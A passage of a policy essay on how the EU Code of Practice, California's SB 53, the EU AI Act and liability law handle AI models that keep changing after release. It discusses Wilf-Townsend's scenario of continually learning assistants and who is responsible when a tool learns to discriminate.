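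Under the Code, a developer must update its report if, for example, further training or access to new tools has made the model materially more capable. For a deliberate change, it must also complete a full risk assessment before release. The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed.

SB 53 requires less assessment but more public disclosure. Every developer it covers has to publish basic facts about the model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define how much change makes a model "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide.

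A developer that releases a version every five hours makes about 1,750 releases a year. Neither the Code nor SB 53 forbids this or automatically requires a report for each one. The Code requires the developer to consider whether the current model still fits the safety case in its last report, so small changes can count once they add up. Under SB 53, the developer could compare each release only with the one before and never find a substantial modification. A better framework would limit the total change since the last published report.

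The Code's six-month deadline is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an important change. New York City's one-year limit on bias audits has the same advantage. But an evaluation can go out of date within days, so a deadline can only supplement a duty to reassess after major changes.

### Who is responsible for what an agent learns from its users

Companies can comply with these rules most easily when they make the updates themselves. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what would happen if a model learned separately from each user. There could then be as many models as users, and some might gain dangerous abilities or lose their safeguards after release. Wilf-Townsend presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a description of current models.

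The argument is a problem for rules that select models by the computing power used to train them, because that figure is a poor measure of a model that later becomes more capable through use. SB 53 partly addresses this by also counting the computing power the developer uses for any later training. That would include a developer's own updates from user data, but probably not learning that a customer runs on a separate copy. The Code addresses changes in capability directly, but this works only if the developer knows about them.

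This objection applies less to the rules for medical devices and other high-risk systems, because those rules depend mainly on what a system is for. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might need to control how developers allow models to change. The FDA already does this for medical devices through change plans, including for devices that adapt to a particular hospital or patient. These plans work because a manufacturer can name the changes and test them, but nobody could write such a complete plan for an assistant that learns any task its user gives it.

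The EU's test for a substantial modification compares a system with the version in its initial conformity assessment, but an ordinary general-purpose assistant has never had such an assessment. An agent with access to a company's files might also begin to rank job applicants as part of a broader task, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. CERRE concludes that the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose does not suit such cases, because it assumes that somebody decided to change the purpose.

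In Wilf-Townsend's example of the liability problem, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the tool every day, and the tool gradually learns to discriminate against clients. The insurance agent caused the change unintentionally and knows far less about AI than the other two parties. The developer knows the most but no longer controls what the tool learns.

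The AI Act would settle only part of this. If the tool sets prices for life or health insurance, it is a high-risk system, and the software company would normally be its provider. That company would have to deal with feedback loops and monitor the tool after release. The company would remain the provider if the learning stayed within an assessed plan. But if the tool went beyond the plan, it is unclear whether the insurance agent's ordinary work would count as a substantial modification. If it did, the agent could take on a provider's duties despite having no means of testing the tool.

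Even a clear answer would not determine who must compensate the clients, because a provider's duties under the Act are separate from liability for damage. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it was defective. But the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, not discrimination alone, so the clients would have to rely on other laws.

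It seems fairest to place most of the responsibility on the company that decides how the tool may learn, because it can limit the updates, test for discrimination and stop the learning if a test fails. An insurance agent who deliberately teaches the tool to discriminate should be liable too. This arrangement works well when the company hosts every copy, as Cursor does with its models. If copies learn on customers' computers, the company may not be able to see what has changed, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual copies could threaten users' privacy.
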